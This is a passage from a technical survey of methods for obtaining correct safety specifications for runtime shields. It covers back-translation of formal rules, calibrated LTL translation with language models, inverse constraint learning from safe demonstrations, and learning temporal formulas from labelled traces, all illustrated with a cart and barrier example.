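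Checking a specification against labelled traces requires less expertise. A person marks short runs as allowed or forbidden, and software checks whether the formula classifies them the same way. The MENTOR system also uses test traces when it writes rules for agents.

It is better to have software compute traces on which two plausible formulas disagree, and ask the author about those, than to choose traces at random. Random traces can work when the formulas disagree often. With the propositions "closed" and "in", there are 4³ = 64 possible traces of three moments. The presence rule allows 27 of them and the entry rule allows 48, counting a trace as allowed if it contains no violation. The rules disagree about 33 traces, so a random trace would separate them about half the time. But a rule that requires a response within ten steps differs from one that allows eleven only on traces where the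 longest delay is exactly eleven steps, and a small random sample could easily miss all of these.

### Translation back into English

Formal proofs do not help if the specification is wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. This example comes from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tests specifications by translating them back into English.

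Their tool uses two language models. The first is given the formal statement and describes what that statement guarantees. It is not given the original requirement, so it cannot simply repeat what the author wanted. The second is given the requirement and the description, but not the formal statement, and decides whether the two match. In one test, a program was supposed to remove the first element of a list. According to the first model's description, the result contained everything except the last element, so the second model rejected the formal statement.

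Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. The formal statements were program contracts in 362 pairs, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The rest were mathematical statements in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The formal statement was faithful in 1,854 pairs and wrong in 1,380. In 1,029 of the faithful pairs, the researchers had reworded the statement without changing its meaning, so that a judge could not succeed just by noticing edits. Dafny's verifier accepted all of the wrong contracts.

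The score is macro recall, which is the average of the share of faithful statements the method accepts and the share of wrong statements it rejects.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

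Most of the improvement came from accepting more faithful statements. Compared with the single model that had the list, claimcheck raised the share of wrong statements rejected from 92.3 to 94.5 per cent in Dafny, but lowered it from 95.9 to 88.4 per cent in Lean. The drop in Lean is a serious drawback for a shield, because accepting a bad rule can let an accident happen, whereas rejecting a good one takes up some of a reviewer's time.

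The separation also helps strong models less. The judge in the table was Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 when it saw both texts in a single call. Adding the separate description while still showing it the formal statement raised these scores by only 0.6 to 3.9 points, and the list alone did about as well.

None of the 3,234 pairs uses temporal logic. English descriptions may blur differences in timing, as they did with the two barrier rules. A more literal description of the entry rule would be "if the barrier is closed and the cart is outside, the cart is still outside one step later". A prompt for temporal formulas should therefore require descriptions of what holds at each time step.

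*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) combines back-translation with tests of the program itself. Its tool, Monty, writes assertions, conditions that a computer can check when a program runs, for Java methods. A language model writes several candidates and translates each back into English. It then scores how well the clauses of the translation match those of the original, and vice versa. Monty averages repeated scores and drops candidates that average below 0.6. It also runs the method on automatically generated inputs to see which assertions hold.

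One requirement says that after an insertion at a valid position in a list, the new element must be at that position. A candidate that left out insertion at the end of the list scored 0.525, so Monty dropped it. Another scored a perfect 1.0 even though it caused an error when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for a missing object, a problem the English description had not revealed. Monty keeps both the best candidate that passed the program tests and the best one that failed, because the programmer may be looking for a bug in the program. It then finds an input on which the two differ, here a null element, and prompts the programmer for the correct behavior.

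The evaluation of Monty covered 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. With the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder, Monty raised precision, the share of returned assertions that were correct, from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one dataset and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. A program that knew the right answers answered the questions in place of a programmer, so the results do not measure how well people answer them. The assertions concern single method calls, so the evaluation does not cover the nested timing of LTL.

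Another method stores an English version next to each formal rule. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* by Bayless and colleagues (2025) deals with written policies. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a language model translates the policy into rules in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, and writes the English version of each. Amazon's Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks use this approach. VERAFI puts such rules in a financial agent's prompt as guidance, whereas a shield would enforce them.

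A reviewer can compare the English version of each formal rule with the policy, but the English version may repeat the policy instead of describing the rule. When Amster and colleagues let the model that writes the descriptions see the requirement, the share of wrong statements that claimcheck detected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

### Agreement and bounds on meaning

If several translations of a requirement differ in meaning, the requirement may be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a tool that uses such differences to find ambiguity in medical device requirements. VERIMED does not yet handle temporal logic.

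Picking a language model's most common translation can be dangerous, as Acar and Goldweber found with an Amazon Web Services (AWS) rule about logging. The rule covers a "stage", a deployed version of a programming interface with methods that other programs can call. Let M mean that the stage has at least one method, and L that every method has logging switched on. Of the model's ten formulas, four were equivalent to M → L, three were equivalent to M ∧ L, and the other three had different meanings. M → L lets a stage with no methods pass, but AWS treats a stage without logging as a violation, so the right formula was M ∧ L.

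Acar and Goldweber avoid voting by arranging the candidates in an entailment graph. An arrow leads from u to v if v is weaker, which means that v allows everything u allows and more. They then look for two kinds of formula:

- A sufficient formula allows nothing that the author wants to forbid.
- A necessary formula forbids nothing that the author wants to allow.

A shield needs a sufficient formula as its rule, because such a formula is safe to enforce. Assumptions about the environment should be necessary instead, because the model must include everything that can really happen.

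The search for a sufficient formula starts from the strongest candidates and tries to move to weaker ones. For a step from u to v, the solver computes the cases that the step would newly allow:

v ∧ ¬u

A language model then checks whether all these cases satisfy the requirement. If so, the search moves to v. Moving from M ∧ L to M → L would newly allow exactly the cases where M is false, which are the stages without methods. The model rejected this step, so the search kept M ∧ L. A second search, which starts from the weakest candidates and moves towards stronger ones, stopped at M → L. The two results differ only in whether a stage without methods counts as compliant, so the author can be asked that specific question.

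Acar and Goldweber prove that this method selects a sufficient formula if the language model never approves a step that it should reject. Wrongly rejecting a step only makes the rule stricter than necessary. Their implementation also assumes, without checking, that the strongest candidates are sufficient to begin with.

They tested the method on 64 AWS rules. For 44 of these, all the candidates were equivalent. An expert judged the selections for the other 20, after deploying both valid and invalid configurations on AWS:

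| How the formula was chosen | Matched the expert | Too strict | Too weak | None chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common meaning | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A model judges each whole formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows used the same language model, so the improvement came from asking about small differences between formulas. In a larger test with 152 statements, an audit found three selected formulas that were too weak and ten sets of candidates that contained no sufficient formula. People inspected only the cases a language model had flagged, so there may have been more errors.

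All these tests concerned cloud policies, but software can also order temporal formulas by strength. For a robot arm near people, G(person → X stopped) is stronger than G(person → F stopped). The weaker rule also allows runs in which the arm always stops eventually but at least once is still moving one step after a person enters. A safety engineer can judge whether that is acceptable without reading either formula.

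### Asking for help when uncertain

A translator can also stop or ask for help when its confidence is low. The system by Sundarsingh and colleagues builds an LTL formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it gives GPT-4o the same prompt ten times, removes invalid answers and merges near-synonyms. It uses the share of remaining answers that agree as its measure of confidence.

These shares do not directly give the probability that an answer is correct, so the system calibrates them on 200 instructions with known formulas. For each instruction i, it finds Fᵢ, the lowest share that the correct answer received at any step from either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek-V3. The score is

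rᵢ = 1 − Fᵢ

For a target success rate of 1 − α, the system sorts the 200 scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position ⌈201(1 − α)⌉ as its threshold q. For a target of 95 per cent, this is the 191st score. For each new translation, the system keeps every answer whose share of the valid answers is at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, the minimum share is 30 per cent.

If one answer remains, the system adds it to the formula. If several remain, it queries DeepSeek-V3 and keeps only the answers that pass for both models. If several still remain, a person chooses one. If no correct answer remains, the person stops the translation.

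For an instruction ξ and its translation φ, the guarantee is

P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α

where ≡ means that the two have the same meaning. The probability is an average over instructions, and the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The new and calibration instructions are independent samples from the same distribution.
- The number of tries and the threshold for merging synonyms stay the same.
- The person picks the correct answer whenever the system offers it.
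- The calibration formulas express what the user would mean by those instructions.

The last assumption can fail even with careful work. One instruction tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" making a delivery. Sundarsingh and colleagues found that it can be read in two ways, each with a different formula, and counted only one as correct. A user who prefers the other reading gets no guarantee for it.

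The dataset contained 1,000 robot errands, such as fetching objects and keeping out of rooms:

| Target success rate | Measured success rate | Formulas that needed a person | The same without DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 36.5% |

Two of the measured rates are slightly below their targets, but chance could explain the differences, because each rate is an average over ten repetitions with only 20 test instructions per repetition.

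A guarantee that holds only on average can still leave a shield with missing or wrong rules. At 99 per cent, a rulebook with 200 rules could have two failed translations on average, possibly of the most important rules. Some failures are visible because the translation stops, but others produce wrong formulas that look finished. A factory would also need its own calibration set, since a guarantee for robot errands does not carry over to machine safety rules.

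### When one model writes the formula and the tests

Many of these tests use a language model in place of the author. In their larger test, Acar and Goldweber used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the candidates, judge the steps and flag possible errors. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 throughout. If the model misinterprets a phrase when writing the formula, it may repeat the mistake when checking it.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly does not solve this, because it can misread the same phrase every time. Acar and Goldweber asked each question about a step five times, and 86 per cent of the questions got the same answer every time. They note that this measures consistency, not correctness. To check correctness, they took the expert's formulas as the intended meaning and ran a solver on the 30 steps that the model had approved. The solver confirmed 22 and found one error, which did not affect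 the selected formula. It could not decide the other seven because some of the context existed only in English.

Using models from different companies may help, but the evidence is limited. Amster and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge and had either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini itself write the descriptions, and the scores differed by at most 1.1 points. However, most of the wrong Isabelle and Rocq statements were simple negations of correct ones, which are easy to notice. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about subtle phrases that several models might misread in the same way.

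A solver avoids these misreadings because it works only with the formulas. It can find runs on which two candidate formulas differ, so a person only has to judge those runs. Amster and colleagues mention a system, ARTEMIS, that shows users such runs for temporal requirements. If a railway manager decides that the cart did nothing wrong when the barrier closed behind it, engineers can keep that run as a labelled trace and test the formula against it after every change.

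## Inferring forbidden states from safe demonstrations

Some safety rules are never written down. Someone driving across rough country avoids slopes that would tip the vehicle over, but may be unable to say at what angle and speed a slope becomes dangerous. Inverse constraint learning infers such rules from recordings of safe behaviour by looking for actions that would have earned the demonstrator more reward but that the demonstrator didn't take. If a driver goes around a field when crossing it would have saved ten minutes, the field was probably off limits.

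The result is a set of forbidden states. It cannot express rules that depend on the order of events, but software can build a shield by treating these states as failures.

### Comparing a reward-seeking learner with a careful demonstrator

Many versions of the method follow a scheme from Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. It assumes that the reward is known and only the constraint is missing. The constraint c gives each state a cost, which is high for forbidden states. The software then does the following:

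1. It starts with a constraint that forbids nothing.
2. It trains a policy, a way of choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
3. It looks for states that this policy visits and the demonstrator avoids, and raises their cost.
4. It trains a new policy under the new constraint and repeats the comparison.

This is a two-level optimization. Let J(π, f) be the average total of a quantity f that policy π collects during a run. For K tasks with rewards r₁ to r_K:

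- Inner level: for each task k, find the policy πₖ that maximizes J(πₖ, rₖ), subject to J(πₖ, c) ≤ δ.
- Outer level: choose the c that maximizes Σ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)], summed over the tasks and averaged over the policies from all rounds so far.

Here πₖᴱ is the demonstrator's policy and δ is a small tolerance. The software solves the inner level by training a policy on the reward r − λc and increasing the weight λ while the policy's cost exceeds δ.

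In the earlier example of the cart and the closed barrier, suppose the cart earns one point for every cell it moves, and the demonstrator earns as much as possible without touching the crossing. The two demonstrations start at speed 2, one from five cells away and the other from four. The learner's reward contains no penalty for the crossing.

| Start | Demonstrator | Learner, round 1 | Learner, round 2 |
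|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (3, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) | (3, 2), (1, 2), (−1, 2), … | (3, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 1), … |
| (4, 2) | (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0) | (2, 2), (0, 2), (−2, 2), … | (2, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1), … |

In the first round the learner drives straight across at speed 2, so the software forbids (1, 2) and the states on and beyond the crossing that the learner visited at that speed. In the second round the learner creeps across at speed 1, and the software forbids those states too. In the third round the learner has no way across and can earn no more than the demonstrator, so the software has no reason to forbid more states.

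### Why one task is not enough

The first demonstration alone gives no evidence that (2, 2) is allowed. If a learner passed through (2, 2), the software would therefore forbid it, even though a cart there can still stop in time. The second demonstration passes through (2, 2), so the software treats it as allowed.

Kim and colleagues expect this problem whenever the demonstrations cover a single task. Training usually includes a bonus for varied behaviour, so the learner eventually visits almost every state it can reach. The constraint that best separates the learner from the demonstrator then forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. With several tasks, a choice that merely suited one task tends not to recur in the others, while a safety rule holds in all of them. A habit the demonstrator keeps in every task, such as always driving on the left side of a wide yard, would still look like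 a rule if it reduced the reward.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a different cell in the rightmost column in each of ten tasks. The learner could walk through the walls and had to infer from the demonstrations that it shouldn't. On the 10-by-10 grid printed in the paper, the constraint learned from one task wrongly marks 15 of the 64 free cells as wall, and seven of these are goals of other tasks. Averaging ten separately learned constraints leaves 16 false walls. The constraint trained on all ten tasks together matches the true maze in every cell. The constraint therefore has to be trained on all the demonstrations together, because combining separately learned constraints doesn't remove the errors.

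Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder in general. Kim and colleagues show that it is possible with as many different demonstrator policies as there are combinations of state and action. Each policy must be optimal, none may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must lower the reward each can achieve. A grid with 100 cells and four moves would need 400 such policies. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery too strong a goal for realistic problems.

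Exact recovery is easier if a person narrows the search. When Kim and colleagues allowed the constraint to depend only on the robot's speed, the procedure found the true speed limit, but somebody had to know in advance that the rule was about speed.

### What safe demonstrations cannot reveal

On the cart, the procedure forbade (1, 2), where nothing has gone wrong yet. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that this happens in general. They distinguish two sets:

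- The failure set F contains the states in which the failure has already happened. For the cart, these are the states with d ≤ 0.
- The backward reachable tube BRT(F) contains F and every state from which the machine can no longer avoid entering F. For the cart, it is F together with (1, 2).

The tube is everything outside the safe region that a shield computes. Their lemma compares a demonstrator who earns as much reward as possible while avoiding F with one who does the same while avoiding BRT(F). Both have exactly the same best policies, for two reasons:

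1. A policy that never enters F never enters the tube either, because from inside the tube it would be bound to end up in F.
2. A policy that never enters the tube never enters F, because F is part of the tube.

The two demonstrators have the same policies to choose from, so they make the same choices. Nobody can tell from the runs whether a demonstrator was following the rule "stay off the crossing" or the rule "stay off the crossing, and never be one cell away at speed 2".

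The lemma shows that the demonstrations fit both sets. A theorem then shows that an ideal version of the procedure settles on the tube after a single round. It assumes perfect training, a constraint that can be any function of the state, and a bonus for random behaviour in both the learner's and the demonstrator's objective. The bonus makes each of them visit every state that its constraint doesn't rule out. If ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the demonstrator visit state s, the best constraint for telling them apart is

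c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

Inside the tube, the demonstrator's figure is zero and the learner's is not, so c is infinite. Everywhere else, both figures are positive, so c is finite.

Real demonstrators don't visit every safe state, and any safe state they miss also gets an infinite cost. Using many tasks helps, because a state needs to appear in only one of them.

Chance causes the opposite error. Qadri and colleagues define the tube for the worst possible disturbance, but a demonstrator can be lucky. On wet rails, where the cart may slide, (2, 2) belongs to the tube. If a demonstrator passes through (2, 2) without sliding, the safe recording gives the software evidence that the state is allowed.

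To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to drive round a circular obstacle. One could reverse at a speed of up to 0.9, the other at only 0.1, and a disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 in each direction. For each car, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals and ran the learning procedure for five rounds. They also computed the true tubes from the equations of motion.

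Each learned constraint resembled the tube of its own car, and the remaining errors came partly from areas the demonstrations hardly covered. The sluggish car had the larger tube, while the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who often used agile machines, believed they were recovering the failure set itself.

### One learned rule on three carts

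The tube depends on how quickly a machine can stop, so a constraint learned from one machine may be wrong for another. Suppose two other carts differ from the demonstrator's in how they stop. The first can stop at once from any speed. The second is heavier and rolls one cell further than the demonstrator's on the step in which it brakes to a stop.

| Cart | States with d ≥ 1 and no escape | Learned rule as it stands | Learned rule after a new safety game |
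|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's | (1, 2) | correct | correct |
| Stops at once | none | too strict | too strict |
| Heavier | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) | too lax | correct |

The cart that stops at once could safely arrive at (1, 2) and brake there. The learned rule forbids this, so from (5, 2) the cart needs three steps to reach the barrier instead of two. A new safety game doesn't help, because the software treats (1, 2) as a failure and cannot detect that it isn't one.

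The rule is dangerous for the heavier cart if a shield uses it only as a list of states to avoid. At (2, 2), the shield lets the cart slow to speed 1 because (1, 1) isn't on the list, but from (1, 1) the heavier cart rolls onto the crossing even if it brakes. If the software instead solves the safety game again, using the heavier cart's model and treating the learned states as failures, it removes (1, 1) in the first pass and (2, 2) in the second, which leaves the correct safe region.

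Qadri and colleagues' ordering of the tubes implies that recalculating the tube in this way for a heavier, less agile machine forbids nothing extra, although they describe the move to such a machine as over-cautious. The learned set lies inside that machine's tube, and from any state outside the tube the machine can stay outside for ever, so it never has to enter the learned set.

For shielding, the method therefore yields an estimate of the safe region for one machine, not a specification such as "never be on the crossing while the barrier is closed", which would apply to all three carts.

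Qadri and colleagues suggest two ways to get closer to the failure set. The first is to collect demonstrations from machines that handle differently and forbid only the states that every learned constraint forbids. If the tubes are nested, as they are for the carts, this gives the tube of the most agile machine, so adding less agile machines doesn't help.

The other is to let the constraint depend only on features unrelated to how the machine moves. If the cart's constraint can depend on d but not v, it cannot forbid (1, 2) without also forbidding (1, 0), which the demonstrator visits. The procedure then finds d ≤ 0, the true failure set. The same restriction would prevent the procedure from learning a real speed limit, so a person has to decide which features matter.

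### Barrier functions trained on inferred labels

Cars and drones have continuous states, which a table of allowed actions can't list. A control barrier function B does a similar job. It is zero or positive on the states that count as safe, and at every moment the software chooses a control u that satisfies

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while it is large, but it cannot fall once it reaches zero, so the machine never leaves the safe set. If the main controller's choice breaks this condition, the software uses the nearest control that meets it.

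Engineers can derive B from a known failure set and exact equations of motion, but this requires too much computation for complex machines. A neural network can instead learn B from examples of safe and unsafe states. Demonstrations contain no unsafe examples, so earlier methods had to guess them, and ROCBF and iDBF both do this by treating unusual states as unsafe. ROCBF labels the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe, while iDBF labels states that follow from actions the demonstrator would rarely take.

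Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, get the labels by comparing the demonstrator with a controller that pursues the goal without regard to safety. States that the controller passes through and the demonstrator avoids count as unsafe. These are the collision rates in four simulated tasks:

| Task | Inferred labels | True labels | ROCBF |
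|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 75.0% |

ROCBF's zero in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the robot reached its goal in only 9.8 per cent of runs, compared with 80.6 per cent when using inferred labels.

The method worked less well on the drone, a more complex machine. With true labels the drone rarely hit the ground, so most of its crashes must come from how the software inferred the labels. Part of the cause was a shortcut that put off training the barrier function until the last round. Without the shortcut, the collision rate fell to 9.3 per cent, still about six times the rate with true labels. Results also depended heavily on the cut-off above which a state counted as unsafe. Yang and Sibai set this cut-off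 separately for each task, between 0.3 and 0.6.

### Forty human demonstrations per task

Programs produced the demonstrations in all these experiments. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) instead used people, who steered simulated robots with a keyboard. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks, and none of the demonstrations broke a safety rule.

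The SafeQIL algorithm uses a classifier to estimate how much each state resembles the demonstrated ones, rather than producing an explicit constraint. In unfamiliar states, training penalizes the agent and discourages reward estimates higher than what a demonstrator would get from a comparable state. This lowers the value the agent assigns to unexplored shortcuts.

The table shows the average total safety cost per episode, not a percentage. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a range of plausible constraints, and SAC is an ordinary learning algorithm without constraints.

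| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 34.2 | 63.0 | 49.2 | 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 29.3 | 5.5 | 392.2 | 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 70.1 | 34.7 | 299.3 | 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 57.2 | 55.8 | 245.4 | 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with SAC. VICRL had a lower cost than SafeQIL in three tasks, but earned less reward in all three. In the button task, VICRL's average reward was −14.1 and SafeQIL's was −3.8, while people earned 14.1, so neither method really learned the task. The results also varied widely between the three training runs. SafeQIL's cost in the button task had a standard deviation of 73, which was more than its average.

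People completed every task without a violation, and no algorithm that learned from their demonstrations came close. SafeQIL also produces nothing a shield could enforce, because it spreads what it learns about safety across the agent's reward estimates.

### Asking for the right demonstration

Many demonstrations are uninformative. If a cart starts ten cells away and stops after two moves, its run shows nothing about the crossing. A run that starts at (3, 2) and has to reach the barrier quickly is more useful, because it shows that the demonstrator brakes even though this takes longer.

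*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes software that chooses which demonstrations to request. It represents the constraint as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. In each round, the software samples several constraints that fit the demonstrations so far and finds the point on each one's boundary where the model is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal for which the shortest safe path should touch the obstacle near that point, and asks for a demonstration.

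For three obstacle shapes and a simulated wheeled robot, the learned constraints classified between 99.56 and 100 per cent of sampled points correctly. With randomly chosen starts and goals, accuracy was between 94.92 and 99.12 per cent. For a quadcopter, the method raised accuracy from 94.23 to 99.19 per cent.

Most of the errors it avoided were near the edges of the obstacles, where a shield has to be right. But Qiu and colleagues didn't measure how often a robot using the learned constraint would hit something. A single accuracy figure also counts a safe point marked as unsafe the same as an unsafe point marked as safe. The method assumes that the equations of motion are known and that each demonstration is at least locally optimal, but people often leave more room around obstacles than they need to.

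### Learning without unsafe data

In the cart example, the learner had to drive over the crossing in two rounds before the software forbade it. This is harmless in a simulator, but many machines don't have a good simulator. ICSDICE, an earlier method, avoids new experiments by using a fixed set of recordings, but someone must already have made those recordings, including runs that may have broken the constraint.

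A method from October 2026 infers the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, first train a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. The software then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly at random, and uses the network to predict what would have happened. For each altered run it computes

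A = (predicted reward of the altered run) − (predicted reward of the original)

Both terms include an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends. If A is positive, the demonstrator passed up a higher reward, and the software treats the altered run as forbidden. For the cart, the software could take the demonstration at (3, 2), replace "slow to 1" with "stay at 2", and find that the cart would have travelled farther.

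A lemma supports this step. If the demonstrator's run is the best possible safe run and the predictions are exact, any altered run that earns more must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise, the demonstrator could have followed the altered run and then continued safely, for a higher total. The lemma doesn't identify which step breaks the constraint. Training raises the average cost of the whole run, which can also raise the cost of harmless states along the way.

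Zhang and colleagues tested the learned constraints in four mazes by planning a route through the states that each constraint allowed. The table gives the share of time steps that violated the true constraint:

| Maze | True constraint | Zhang and colleagues | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

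The simulated vehicle sometimes cut corners on its route even with the true constraint, so not every violation is caused by the learned rule. On five simulated robots, the new method had between 35 and 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, the average fell from 87.5 to 2.8 violating steps per 1,000-step episode. In these robot tests, only the constraint was learned from purely safe data. The controller was trained using the ICSDICE procedure, which appears to filter a mixed set of recordings with the learned constraint.

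If a person can supply the form of the rule, one demonstration may be enough. Zhang and colleagues considered rules of the form "stay to the right of position θ". For two robots, the true value of θ was −3. The estimate for the first was −2.98. The estimate for the second was −2.05, which forbids almost a whole unit of safe space. ICSDICE's estimate for the second robot was −3.99, which permits almost a whole unit of forbidden space.

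### Which guarantees survive

A shield built from a learned set guarantees that the agent stays out of that set if the model and the labelling function are correct. The guarantee covers the real hazard only if the learned set contains the whole failure set. Extra states make the shield stricter than necessary but not less safe. Leaving out states such as (1, 2) is also harmless, because the safety game finds them. But if the cart's learning procedure stopped after its first round, the learned set would lack (0, 1), and the shield would let the cart move over the crossing at speed 1.

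Barrier functions also lose their guarantee of correctness when they are neural networks, as Yang and Sibai acknowledge. This happens even when the labels are right, because the proof that a machine never leaves the safe set requires the condition on B to hold at every safe state, and training checks it only at sampled ones.

Kim and colleagues do prove something about the true constraint c\*. For a single task, at least one of the constraints from the successive rounds leads to a policy π that earns at least as much as the demonstrator and satisfies

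J(π, c\*) − J(πᴱ, c\*) ≤ ε̄T

Here T is the length of a run and ε̄ is the average error in choosing the constraint, which shrinks with more rounds. A similar bound holds for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, but it has an extra error term that takes about four times as many tasks to halve. Both results require the true constraint to be among the candidates. Both also concern averages, so an agent could meet the bound and still crash in a few runs, which a shield with correct inputs would prevent.

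Further safe demonstrations can directly reveal where a learned rule is too strict, because demonstrators may enter states that it forbids. A rule that is too lax permits everything the demonstrators do, so the only sign of the mistake is indirect. If a learner obeys the rule and still earns more reward than the demonstrator, it has probably found something that the rule should forbid. This inference depends on having the right reward and a demonstrator who was trying to maximize it.

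## Learning temporal rules from recorded behaviour

A rule about order, such as "sound the horn before entering the crossing", has to be written as a formula or an automaton, and software can search for one that fits recorded runs. But safe runs alone always fit many rules, including one that permits everything, so the search also needs examples of forbidden runs or other information about what the rule should look like.

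### The smallest formula that separates two sets of traces

In the basic problem, a person supplies a set P of allowed traces and a set N of forbidden ones. The software has to find an LTL formula that is true of every trace in P and false of every trace in N. If no trace is in both sets, such a formula always exists. For each allowed trace a and forbidden trace b, take a formula φ_ab that is true of a and false of b, and combine them all:

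⋁ ⋀ φ_ab, with "or" over the traces a in P and "and" over the traces b in N

A formula that only restates the recorded examples generalises poorly to new runs. Most methods therefore look for the smallest formula that fits the examples, because a short rule may generalise better.

In 2018 Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran turned this search into a satisfiability problem, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, describe the encoding and build on it. For a formula with n nodes, each an operator or a proposition, the solver chooses what stands at each node and which nodes are its parts. It also keeps a value y(i, t) for each trace, which is true if the part of the formula under node i holds at moment t. The conditions link these values:

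- If node i is "or" with parts j and k, then y(i, t) = y(j, t) ∨ y(k, t).
- If node i is X with part j, then y(i, t) = y(j, t + 1).
- If node i is U with parts j and k, then y(i, t) = y(k, t) ∨ (y(j, t) ∧ y(i, t + 1)), and part k must hold at t or later.
- The top node is true at the first moment of every allowed trace and false at the first moment of every forbidden one.

Each trace is infinite but ends in a loop that repeats for ever, so the solver has to consider only finitely many time steps. Neider and Gavran's tool, Flie, starts with formula size n = 1 and increases n until the solver succeeds, which guarantees a smallest formula.

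The smallest formula that separates the traces can still be useless. Suppose the cart's propositions are "closed", "horn" and "in". In the allowed trace {closed} {horn} {in}, the cart waits for the barrier to open, sounds its horn and enters. In the forbidden trace {closed, horn} {in}, it sounds its horn and drives through the closed barrier. No single proposition is true of the allowed trace and false of the forbidden one, but the solver can return the two-node formula ¬horn, which means that the horn is silent at the first moment. This formula separates the two traces but has nothing to do with the barrier.

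The search also gets slow. On 485 benchmark problems based on common LTL patterns, with traces of only five to ten moments, Flie took 97 seconds on average and ATLAS, the newer tool by Zhang and colleagues, took 67. Both averages include problems that timed out after three minutes.

### Why allowed traces do not settle the rule

Suppose a demonstrator always stops at a closed barrier and always sounds the horn just before entering. At least four rules fit all the recordings:

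- Barrier rule: G((closed ∧ ¬in) → X ¬in)
- Horn rule: G((¬horn ∧ ¬in) → X ¬in)
- Both rules together
- A rule that permits everything

Without forbidden traces, a search for the smallest formula favours the last of these, or something nearly as empty. Only runs that the demonstrator never produced can separate the four:

| Trace | Barrier rule | Horn rule | Both | Everything permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
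| {closed} {horn} {in} | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| {closed, horn} {in} | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| {} {in} | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

If somebody marks the second trace as forbidden and the third as allowed, only the barrier rule is left.

A theorem E. Mark Gold published in 1967 shows that more recordings don't solve the problem in general. In Gold's setting, a language is a set of finite strings, which here are traces. The learner receives an endless list of strings from one language, with every string in the language appearing at least once, and guesses a language after each string. It identifies the language in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on the right language. Gold proved that if a class of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify every language in the class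 from such lists.

Finite-trace LTL rules form such a class. For any finite set of finite traces, some formula allows exactly those traces, and other formulas, such as G ¬in, allow infinitely many.

The cart illustrates the proof. Suppose the true rule is either "wait at most n steps at the barrier", for some n, or "wait as long as you like". A learner that can identify all of these rules must guess "at most one step" after enough recordings with waits of one step. The recordings then start to include waits of two steps, until the learner guesses "at most two", and so on. The recordings can continue like this and still eventually include every possible run. The true rule is then "wait as long as you like", but the learner never settles on it because its guess keeps changing.

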